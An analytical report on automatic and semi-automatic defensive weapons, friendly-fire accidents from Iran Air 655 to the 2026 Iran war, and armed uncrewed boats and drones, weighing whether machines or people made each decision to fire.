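| Israeli sentry guns | The fence around Gaza | Nothing, in their known use | Choose the target and fire from a control room |

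Aegis is the most flexible of these systems. In most of the modes Paul Scharre describes in his 2018 book *Army of None*, a sailor must act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires at anything that matches the crew's rules on factors such as speed, height and direction, unless somebody stops it. A rule can be narrow enough to cover only one type of missile coming from one direction.

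Trophy, a tank defence system made by the Israeli company Rafael, acts too quickly for a person to veto. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second. The system's radar detects the grenade, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it only if the computer predicts that it will hit the tank. An Israeli tank first used Trophy in combat in 2011, near Gaza. Trophy never targets people, but its blast endangers soldiers walking beside the tank.

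Sentry guns are the best-known "killer robots", but they depend on a human more than any other weapon in the table. Samsung's SGR-A1, built for the border with North Korea, detects people and can challenge them by voice. Reports that it also has an automatic mode have circulated since 2006, but South Korea's military has said that a soldier makes the decision to fire. DoDAAM, another South Korean company, told BBC Future in 2015 that its Super aEgis II turret could originally fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password before the gun can fire.

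These customers had bought a gun that could fire by itself, but they did not want it to. A sentry gun has more time than a Phalanx to classify its targets, but they are much harder to classify.

### Turrets, interceptors and lasers against drones

Cheap drones have created a demand for automatic weapons that are cheaper than a Patriot and can be placed almost anywhere. Turrets that shoot only at the sky avoid the risk of hitting friendly soldiers, the same risk that led the Ukrainian company DevDroid to leave automatic fire out of its guns. In 2025 United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, was raising money for Sky Sentinel, a turret that finds, tracks and shoots at drones with very little human help. United24 said that a prototype had already brought down several Shaheds. Such a turret still has to tell Russian drones from Ukrainian ones, which are numerous and often carry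 no IFF.

The Cipher Brief's account of Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that needs no human approval for each intercept, gives no count of its successes or mistakes. The account is therefore only weak evidence of how the drone performs, though it is good evidence of what its makers want. If an interceptor rams the wrong aircraft, the loss is limited to two cheap machines as long as the other aircraft is an uncrewed drone and the wreckage lands harmlessly.

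In February 2026 the US military used a laser called LOCUST to shoot down a small US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). Earlier that month, the border agency's staff had borrowed such a laser from the army and fired it at a supposed cartel drone, which reportedly turned out to be a party balloon. Officials called the Fort Hancock drone "seemingly threatening", which suggests that people had assessed it, and nobody has reported automatic fire. Funk and Toropin (2026) call the shootdown a case of mistaken identity. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate coordination between the agencies (Reuters, 2026).

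Seven months later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons to bases faster. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," he wrote, as quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Officials must now treat delay in approving such weapons as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov also reports that units can get interim approval while the paperwork continues if tests point to a low or manageable risk.

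The department says that the memo does not change the rules on using these weapons, so it does not newly allow any gun or laser to fire by itself. But it gives reviewers less time to notice a bad classification rule. Sharing reviews could spread one service's mistake to all of them, but it could also spread the warning faster, because a single task force will now hold the technical data and hazard assessments.

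### Data centres, power stations and control posts

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026) writes that drones or missiles struck all three, but Amazon is the better source on the state of its own buildings.

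Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Cloud companies separate these zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. About 60 cloud services were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and Kahn mentions banking and payments among the businesses affected. Tom's Hardware also reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size.

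The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but has not disclosed whether Iran's strikes affected its operations. Iran may have had a military purpose, but nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it succeeded.

None of these accounts mentions a gun, laser or interceptor at the data centres. They relied on the two countries' national air defences, which also cover cities, ports and bases. The strikes give cloud companies and governments a reason to want local defences, but they do not show that any data centre has automatic ones. In the United States a company could not legally use a rooftop automatic gun to shoot down drones, because federal law treats a drone as an aircraft and makes destroying it a crime. A lawyer for the drone industry told Altman and Newdick that even the military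 may shoot down drones there only to protect its own installations and missions.

BBC Future reported in 2015 that Super aEgis II gun turrets were guarding unspecified power plants and pipelines, as well as air bases in the Emirates. This is the closest example of an armed power station, but the manufacturer had an interest in claiming many customers. The guns also need an operator's password. The War Zone has reported plans to put counter-drone lasers at the Cape Canaveral spaceport, where they would protect rockets and launch pads as well as the people who work there. Ukrainian crews protect their drone control posts mainly by hiding, moving and jamming, and no confirmed case of an automatic gun defending such a post has become public.

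On the day of the Amazon strikes, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. The army had moved them there from a nearby base partly because it thought a commercial port would deter Iran from attacking. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Straits Times, describes the army's review of the attack. The port's loudspeaker had given the all-clear about 20 minutes earlier. No radar detected the drone, so an automatic gun linked to the same radars would not have fired.

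### When automatic weapons hit the wrong target

Official inquiries examined most of the older accidents in the table below, while the accounts of the 2026 cases are still provisional.

| Case | Deaths | Cause | Who or what decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | A cruiser's crew mistook an airliner for a fighter | The captain |
| USS Iwo Jima, 1989 | 1 | A Phalanx fired again at a target drone that was already falling | The gun, in an exercise |
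| USS Missouri, 1991 | 0 | A Phalanx apparently fired at the battleship's decoys | The gun, on the usual account |
| British Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Patriot software classified the jet as a missile; its IFF had failed | The crew, trusting the software |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Patriot operators and a command centre took the jet for a missile | Accounts differ |
| South African gun, 2007 | 9 | Mechanical failure | Nobody |
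| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | 0 | A cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a missile | The captain |
| Three US F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | 0 | Mistaken identity | Reportedly a Kuwaiti fighter pilot |
| Homes in Bahrain, 2026 | 0 (32 injured) | A Patriot missile probably exploded overhead | Unknown |
| US border agency drone, Texas, 2026 | 0 | Mistaken identity and poor coordination | Apparently an operator |

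The death on USS Iwo Jima came from a mistake in the last step of the engagement. In October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone during an exercise off the American coast. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun still treated it as a threat and fired again. Iwo Jima was in the line of fire, and shells hit its bridge and killed an officer.

USS Missouri was damaged during a real attack in February 1991, when Iraq fired anti-ship missiles at the battleship. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, and the Phalanx on its escort, USS Jarrett, which was in automatic mode, reportedly locked on to it. Four shells hit Missouri, which was three to five kilometres from Jarrett. That is far beyond the gun's effective range but within the 5.5 km maximum given by Military Wiki. Sceptics point out that chaff drifts too slowly for a Phalanx to classify it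 as a threat, and suspect that a sailor fired the gun manually. The best-known Phalanx accident may therefore have been caused by a person rather than the automatic mode, though no evidence of manual firing has emerged.

In the same attack, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester had to decide whether a radar blip was an Iraqi missile or a returning American aircraft. He correctly judged that it was a missile, and Gloucester shot it down. Afterwards he couldn't explain how he had known.

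### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal but got no answer because the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

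The classification rule was far too broad because it was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, rather than on those Iraq might have had. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the wider airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without direct links to headquarters, not that the Patriot fired by itself.

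The soldiers had a veto and about a minute to decide, compared with 44 seconds in the earlier example of a missile seen at 20 km. But they had very little information that might have persuaded them to use the veto. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training, however, had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms.

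The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but this shot was meant to protect the battery itself. The American investigation reached the same conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Soldiers were inside the battery, so this was site and platform defence. The case shows how a self-defence rule can lead to deaths even when everyone follows it.

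Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16 as a threat. The F-16's pilot responded by attacking the radar, but nobody died.

On 2 April a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, whose F/A-18 was returning from a mission near Karbala. More than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day, according to UPI (2003), and in his last email home White had named American Patriots among his main worries. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Adding more people therefore does little to prevent such a mistake if they all depend on similar radar tracks. Scharre gives the machine a larger role, writing that an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" and that, because the system was in automatic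 mode, it then fired without a separate order to shoot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board knew that identification had been a problem for years and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Operators would also need the skills for a greater role, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an army briefing's conclusion that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track other air traffic.

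Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of the Patriot, suggested a simpler safeguard in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He proposed banning Patriots from shooting at aircraft, since they had no reason to do so while Iraq's air force was grounded. But the crews thought they were firing at missiles, so a ban would have saved White and the Tornado's crew only if the system had first recognised their jets as aircraft.

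### A gun that nobody fired

In October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatla. It swung round while firing, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Journalists called it a robot cannon and at first speculated about a software fault, because the gun could aim itself by computer. The army's inquiry attributed the deaths to a mechanical failure, reportedly a sheared pin.

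If so, no software chose the soldiers as targets, and the accident provides little evidence about whether machines can classify people. Critics of autonomous weapons often cite it anyway. The accident is better evidence for fitting a physical stop that prevents a powered gun from turning towards its own side. Such a stop would work whether the fault was in a pin or in the software.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

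On 2 March 2026 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire.

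AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reporting that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles, which would mean that a pilot made the decision. Many readers had taken "air defenses" to mean ground-based missiles, possibly automatic ones. Neither military had confirmed the weapon when Air Data News covered the case. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots have since claimed on state television that their raid caused the confusion. They had an obvious reason to boast, although CENTCOM did say that Iranian aircraft were attacking at the time.

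A week later an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood of Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. The US military blamed an Iranian drone. Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported that Bahrain's government acknowledged on 21 March that a Patriot had been involved in intercepting a drone there. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair used videos and photographs to trace the missile's path from a battery they believe is American. They calculate that the missile was at most about 240 metres above sea level when it passed out of view, just before the flash. The damage was spread over several streets, with no crater and no visible drone parts, whereas a Shahed drone usually explodes on impact.

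They have "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American Patriot missile was passing over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion, and they believe it caused most of the damage by blowing up at low altitude. They think the battery most likely fired two missiles at one target and the second malfunctioned. They can't rule out that the missile hit a real drone, or that it was following a false radar echo. Only the false echo would be a mistake in selecting a target. No public evidence shows whether a soldier or the computer launched the missile.

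### Mistakes that people made themselves

The deadliest case in the table involved an advanced automatic system, but its crew made the decision to fire. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it about seven minutes after take-off. All 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but under stress some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed.

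A narrow automatic rule, such as one for fast objects diving at the ship, would not have triggered an attack on a climbing airliner, but a rule as broad as the Patriot's in 2003 might have.

People still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, forcing both crew members to eject, and nearly hit a second one. The captain gave the order. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation blamed rushed training and failed equipment, among other causes. In September 2025 Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at what they took to be a drone. *'They just shot at a plane'* (sUAS News, 2026) says that they may have been shooting at a passenger plane. The military first said that the plane had passed ten minutes earlier. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, its revised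 report no longer rules out that the plane was passing during the shooting, though it was 2,800 metres up.

A pilot probably fired the shot in the Kuwait shootdown, and the captain of USS Gettysburg ordered the one from that ship. New Lines Magazine nevertheless treats the Kuwait shootdown as a warning about AI and links it with the Gettysburg case and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The Patriot cases are the critics' best evidence, because the software misidentified the aircraft and the soldiers accepted the result.

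Automatic defences have also had successes. In January 2024 the Phalanx on USS Gravely destroyed a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship, when little else could have stopped it. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in 2003, and the Defense Science Board called them a "substantial success", Fox News reported. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, says they did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where those were going to land. These successes support automatic fire at missiles, particularly at sea, but support it less where 1,000 friendly aircraft fly each day.

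### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

The Patriots' friendly-fire rate in 2003 varies widely depending on what one counts. They are known to have shot down nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their known hits were friendly. At 1,000 flights a day, about 14,000 flights took place in the two weeks between the start of the invasion and White's death, so the Patriots shot down one flight in 7,000. The first rate leaves out the aircraft that the Patriots correctly did not fire on, while the second includes thousands of flights that never came near a battery.

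Calculating a useful accident rate would require the number of friendly aircraft that a system tracked while it was free to fire, and the number of those it fired at. Armed forces do not publish these figures. CENTCOM did not even announce how many Patriot missiles its forces had fired. Navies do not release the hours that their Phalanx guns spend in automatic mode, and most of those hours probably pass in empty seas, with nothing nearby for the gun to fire at by mistake.

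The count of accidents is also incomplete. Inquiries into deaths usually become public in some form, but an incident in which a battery locks on to a friendly jet and holds fire may be recorded only in a classified log. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is also classified. In several of the known cases, investigators or outside experts disagree about whether the machine or a person fired.

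Comparing these weapons with people leaves the same gaps. The automatic and semi-automatic weapons in the table killed 13 people, nine of them because of a mechanical fault. The crew of Vincennes killed 290, but all of them were on one airliner, so a single incident accounts for the whole difference.

Even a reliable accident rate for warships would not apply to an uncrewed patrol boat. Sailors near a Phalanx can switch it off after its first mistake, and they have a strong interest in doing so when friendly aircraft are nearby, but nobody can stop an uncrewed boat from firing again if it has lost its communications link.

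## Uncrewed craft armed to defend themselves

Armed forces have fitted weapons to some uncrewed aircraft and boats so that their operators can shoot at attackers. This dates back to at least 2002, and the war in Ukraine has made it much more common. In the best-documented cases, a person gave the order to fire remotely. In other cases, mostly in peacetime, a rival seized or wrecked an uncrewed craft that could not shoot back, and the owner's government had time to choose its response.

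### A Predator with Stingers

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British aircraft patrolled two no-fly zones there, and Iraq kept trying to shoot them down. The Predator, a slow propeller-driven American drone, was an easy target. *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002) reports that Iraqi ground fire brought down two in 2001 and possibly a third. These attacks led the US to fit some Predators with Stingers, small heat-seeking missiles, according to The War Zone's *Russian Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drones Now Armed With Air-To-Air Missiles* (2025).

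On 23 December 2002 an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter attacked an armed Predator drone, and both aircraft fired missiles. The Iraqi missile diverted the Predator's Stinger, and the MiG then destroyed the drone, according to Guinness World Records' *First aerial battle involving an unmanned aerial vehicle*. The U.S. Air Force's *First Predator strike takes out anti-air threat* describes the Predator as "remotely piloted from a ground control station", so a crew on the ground almost certainly fired the Stinger.

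American officials played down the loss. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said he did not see it as an escalation, because Iraq had been trying for months to shoot down aircraft "manned and unmanned". General Richard Myers, the country's most senior officer, called the shootdown "a lucky shot" and also denied that it was an escalation, according to PBS's *U.S. Plane Shot Down Over Iraq* (2002), which puts the drone's price at $3.7 million. In these accounts, neither man cited the absence of a pilot as a reason for playing down the loss. Rhem's story, which the Pentagon's press service published, doesn't mention that the drone had fired.

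The War Zone treats the episode as a precedent for deterrence because Iraq reportedly made no further attempts on American drones. This is weak evidence, since the invasion began 12 weeks later and the Pentagon's list of lost Predators also has a gap of more than 14 months before the encounter. The Predator's missile missed, so an Iraqi pilot could just as well have concluded that the drone's weapons were little threat.

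### Sea drones that shot down aircraft

Ukraine has used small uncrewed boats packed with explosives to attack Russian ships since 2022. Russia sent helicopters and jets to destroy the boats with gunfire, so Ukraine mounted air-to-air missiles on some of the boats.

On 31 December 2024, Group 13, a unit of Ukrainian military intelligence, fired R-73 heat-seeking missiles from Magura V5 boats at Russian helicopters near Cape Tarkhankut in Crimea. Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM* that the agency first claimed it had destroyed one Mi-8 helicopter and damaged another. Two days later the agency raised its claim to two destroyed and one damaged. Romanenko (2025) notes in *Defence Intelligence reveals details of Ukraine's historic destruction of two Russian helicopters* that several Russian military bloggers had by then also reported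 two losses, which makes the claim more credible than most.

Whether the boats were defending themselves depends on where the account begins. Espreso (2024) describes the footage as showing a Russian fighter and two helicopters trying to intercept the boats, and a clip that began as a helicopter turned towards a boat would look like pure self-defence. But Group 13's commander said that his unit usually hides from aircraft and on this mission was "specifically looking for aerial targets", so each side had come to attack the other.

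The commander also said that once a helicopter appears on camera, it takes "just a minute to get into a favourable position and strike". That is enough time for a person to decide whether to strike, and Kyiv Post reports that the boat's operator targeted the first Mi-8.

Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that uncrewed boats of a newer type shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters with American-designed Sidewinder missiles on 2 May 2025. He told The War Zone that three boats took part and two of them fired (*Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*, 2025). He said that a civilian ship rescued the first jet's crew and that, according to preliminary reports, the second crew died.

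The loss of the first jet is better documented than that of the second. Video of the first appeared online, and Russian channels acknowledged the loss. Budanov said that no images existed of the second, and The War Zone could not verify his account. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* also credits the boats with downing both jets and says that human pilots controlled the boats. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine unveils Magura v7 naval drone* (2025) explains that the missiles sit on fixed rails, so aiming one requires turning the whole boat. The same article says that the boat can operate "autonomously" for 48 hours, or for up to seven days with a generator, but it uses the word to describe endurance and not who selects targets.

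The Russian commentator Vladislav Shurygin wrote that the Ukrainians had "lured it out and caught it", which suggests another ambush. He added that ordinary first-person-view drones had destroyed Ukrainian boats the same night. Two Majors, a popular Russian channel, concluded that Russia should hunt the boats with drones instead of sending planes to strafe them. If Russia did this consistently, missiles fired from the boats would no longer kill pilots.

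### Missiles on Russian drones

Ukraine uses fighters and helicopters, some with a gunner at the door, to shoot down the long-range Shahed drones that Russia sends against its cities. In December 2025 a Ukrainian group published video of a Shahed with an R-60, a Soviet heat-seeking missile, mounted on its nose. Ukrainian military intelligence said that the purpose was to threaten the aircraft and make them less effective at interception, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russian Geran drone armed with missile* (2025). (Geran is the Russian name for the Shahed.)

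The agency's description of how the weapon probably works appears in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intel reveals new Russian drone* and Militarnyi's *Russia Used Shahed Drone Armed With R-60 Air-to-Air Missile for Second Time* (2026):

1. One camera in the nose and another behind the launcher film the surroundings.
2. A mesh modem, a radio that can pass signals from one drone to the next, sends the picture to an operator in Russian-held territory or beyond.
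3. If an aircraft comes into view, the operator points the drone at it and sends the launch command.
4. The missile's heat seeker locks on and steers the missile to the aircraft.

In another version, the seeker locks on before launch and signals this to the operator, who then decides whether to fire. Both versions are semi-autonomous. The War Zone considers human control "a near certainty". Genovese (2025) is more cautious, saying in *Air-to-Air Missiles on Russian GERAN-2 Drones* that Russia may have added AI-based targeting. The cameras and modem make an operator more likely, but they don't rule out software that could also launch the missile.

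Militaries usually have little reason to arm a cheap machine in its own defence, but the Shahed is an exception. Ukrainian pilots can't tell which Shaheds carry a missile, so arming a few may make pilots keep their distance from all of them. Few armed Shaheds are known. Militarnyi counted a second in January 2026, and in April Ukraine's security service found R-60 missile fragments after an attack on the Chernihiv region. The missile was meant for aircraft intercepting drones, according to SSU (2026). Ukrainian forces also recovered a Shahed with a shoulder-fired type of missile that an operator could launch by video link, according to United24 Media's *Russia arms jet-powered Shahed with R-60 missile originally built for Soviet fighters*. By comparison, Russia launched some 250 Shaheds in the attack of 7 February alone.

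One drone filmed that month carried its R-60 facing backwards. United24 Media's *Russia flips missiles backwards on drones to counter Ukrainian air interceptors* suggests that this improves the chance of hitting a helicopter that follows the drone. A backward-facing missile is useful mainly against a pursuer, whereas a forward-facing one could be used to hunt aircraft. Of all the weapons in the Ukrainian war, the backward-facing missile comes closest to defence of uncrewed systems in the strict sense, although the drone it protects is on its way to attack something.

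Nobody has confirmed that one of these missiles has hit anything. Alexander Kots, a Russian war reporter, claims three kills, which Soha's *UAV Geran-2 phóng tên lửa R-60 hạ gục Mi-24* (2026) sets out:

| Ukrainian aircraft | Deaths | Kots's claim | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su-27 fighter, 8 December 2025 | Not given | A Geran's missile hit it | Ukraine confirmed the crash but gave no cause |
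| Mi-24 helicopter, 17 December 2025 | 4 | A Geran's missile hit it | A preliminary investigation found a collision with a drone |
| Mi-24 helicopter, reported 9 February 2026 | 2 | A missile hit its engine as it approached the drone | Ukraine gave no cause |

The brother of one of the dead, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Loses Mi-24 Helicopter Crew During Combat Mission*, said there was a collision, and Ukrainian News' *4 Ukrainian pilots killed in Mi-24 helicopter collision with Shahed* (2025) gives the same cause. The EurAsian Times' *1st Air-To-Air Kill For Russian Interceptor Drone?* calls the evidence for a missile in that case largely circumstantial. On the February loss, Wilk and Żochowski (2026), in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, write only that "some sources" blame a missile from a Shahed. Even Kots, who has good reason to exaggerate what the drones can do, says a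 crew was directly controlling the drone when it fired in February.

### Machines against machines

In 2026 Ukraine began to report that its armed boats had defeated other uncrewed craft. In April the country's drone forces released video of an interceptor drone that took off from a sea drone and destroyed a Shahed. Mandiner's *Új korszak a drónháborúban* (2026) explains that launching interceptors at sea is attractive because Shaheds often fly over open water that air defences on land cannot reach. In this case the boat was a launch pad for defending the country, and nothing suggests that the Shahed was attacking the boat.

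On 12 September the Ukrainian navy announced what it called the first battle between uncrewed boats. It said its Sargan-3000, a boat with a heavy machine gun, had sunk a Russian one after military intelligence detected it. The Kyiv Independent could not verify this, and its *'First-ever battle'* (2026) describes the gun as a "remote weapons station", meaning a gun mount that an operator aims and fires remotely using a camera. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine triumphs in 'first-ever' drone-vs-drone boat battle* (2026) calls the same gun an "automatic turret", which could easily mislead readers into thinking that software fired it. Neither article reports that the Russian boat attacked first.

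In October a Sargan-3000 shot down a Shahed that a Russian operator was steering by radio. *Sea drone vs. air drone* (Vivdych, 2026) calls the encounter "operator against operator".

Uncrewed craft can also survive an attack by evading it instead of shooting back. When a Russian helicopter opened fire on a Ukrainian drone near Sochi in September, the drone manoeuvred out of the way and went on to hit a tanker, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Maneuvers Under Fire From Russian Helicopter and Strikes Tanker* (2026).

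### Escorts for aircraft, satellites and cables

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and carry their own missiles. A jet that fires to protect the pilot beside it is carrying out site and platform defence. Australia has tested a similar aircraft, the MQ-28, which destroyed a target drone with a missile in December 2025 after the crew of an accompanying radar aircraft authorised the shot.

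France announced in 2019 that it wanted small patrol satellites to guard its military ones, and its defence minister spoke of lasers that could blind a hostile satellite. She was reacting to a Russian satellite that had approached a French-Italian communications satellite two years earlier. No one is aboard any of these satellites, so this is a case of defending uncrewed systems. But the approach took place in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays in constant view of its ground station and another normally needs hours or days to come close. The two best reasons for automatic fire, that an attack may come too fast for a human to respond and that the link to the operator may be lost, are therefore weak there.

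Tom's Hardware reports that American and British sea drones also help protect undersea cables and pipelines. The article does not say that they carry weapons for this, and an unarmed boat can protect a cable by watching for ships that drag their anchors across it.

### Who gave the order to fire

| Case | Who ordered the shot | Was the craft defending itself? |
|---|---|---|
| US Predator, 2002 | Almost certainly its remote crew | Yes, against a fighter that was attacking it |
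| Ukrainian boats and Mi-8s, 2024 | Remote operators | Partly; it was also an ambush |
| Ukrainian boats and Su-30s, 2025 | Remote operators | Probably another ambush |
| Shaheds with missiles, 2025–26 | A remote operator, if the missile was ever fired | That is the reported purpose |
| Ukrainian boat and Russian boat, 2026 | Apparently a remote operator | No sign of it |
| Ukrainian boat and Shahed, 2026 | A remote operator | Unclear |

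These cases show that militaries already want to protect uncrewed craft with lethal force, but none shows an uncrewed system choosing by itself to fire in its own defence. In several of them, a heat seeker guided the missile after launch towards an aircraft that a person had decided to shoot at. There may be unreported cases, because governments at war seldom release the weapon logs that would reveal them.

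### Losses that went unanswered

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider, a small research drone, from the South China Sea off the Philippines. The USNS Bowditch, a survey ship with a civilian crew, was only a few hundred metres away and about to recover it. The Americans demanded it back by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed off. The Pentagon protested that the glider was sovereign property. China said it had picked up an unknown object to keep shipping safe. Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote that China could keep the glider, but China returned it after five days. The public argument was about ownership, and the glider's lack of a crew played little part in it.

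Whether a crew was aboard mattered much more in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone with the wingspan of an airliner and worth more than $100 million. Trump said the next day that "we had nobody in the drone" and that it would have made a big difference if there had been. He then called off the air strike described earlier because of the deaths it would cause. His government imposed new sanctions, and American officials told reporters that it had also attacked Iranian military computers. An Iranian general claimed that his forces had spared a crewed American patrol plane nearby with 35 people aboard. If that is true, both governments acted as though shooting down a crewed aircraft was more likely to start a war than shooting down an uncrewed one.

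Iran twice seized American sail drones in 2022. These small uncrewed boats carry cameras and other sensors for months at a time. In late August, a Revolutionary Guard ship towed one in the Persian Gulf and released it about four hours later, after the US Navy had sent a patrol ship and a helicopter. A few days later, an Iranian frigate took two more from the Red Sea and held them overnight while American destroyers waited nearby. Iran said the boats were a danger to shipping. It returned them, but the Navy reported that the cameras were missing. The United States called Iran's actions unlawful and unprofessional, and again put little emphasis on the fact that nobody was aboard.

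On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters harassed an American MQ-9 drone, a larger successor to the Predator, over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and one hit its propeller, so its remote crew had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, published the drone's video and kept flying, though reportedly farther from Crimea. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said the harassment was deliberate but he did not yet know whether the collision was.

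Only the 2019 incident directly supports the idea that these incidents stayed small because no crew was aboard, since only then did a leader give that as his reason. Governments sometimes hold back even when people die. In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 surveillance plane and killed all 31 men aboard. President Nixon considered air strikes but settled for a naval show of force and escorts for later flights. The absence of a crew makes restraint easier to explain to voters but does not guarantee it, since Trump came close to bombing Iran over an uncrewed aircraft.

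### What changes if the machine shoots back

In each of the peacetime cases, nobody had died and the American government had hours or days to decide how to respond to the loss. Diplomats could get the glider and the sail drones back. This gives rivals a low-risk way to probe each other. China could find out how the United States would react to a seizure, and the United States could keep watching waters that Iran and Russia wanted to keep to themselves while risking only a machine. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, has used war games to test whether leaders respond more mildly to the loss of a drone.

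If the sail drone that Iranians took in tow in August 2022 had carried an automatic gun and fired on them, several sailors might have been killed to protect a small boat that Iran in fact released within hours. The drone's lack of a crew would not have calmed Tehran, which would have had to explain the deaths to its public. An American patrol ship close at hand would have been an obvious target. Washington would have had to defend a shot that no American had decided to fire at that moment.

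A weapon would have made less difference in the other cases. A missile from the ground shot down the Global Hawk, which could hardly have hit the launcher in time. The MQ-9 might have hit a Su-27, but its software would first have had to determine whether a pilot who flies close and dumps fuel is attacking, and even the Pentagon was partly undecided about that afterward. An operator can also choose to lose the drone rather than fire, but a firing rule written beforehand can include that choice only if somebody thought of it.

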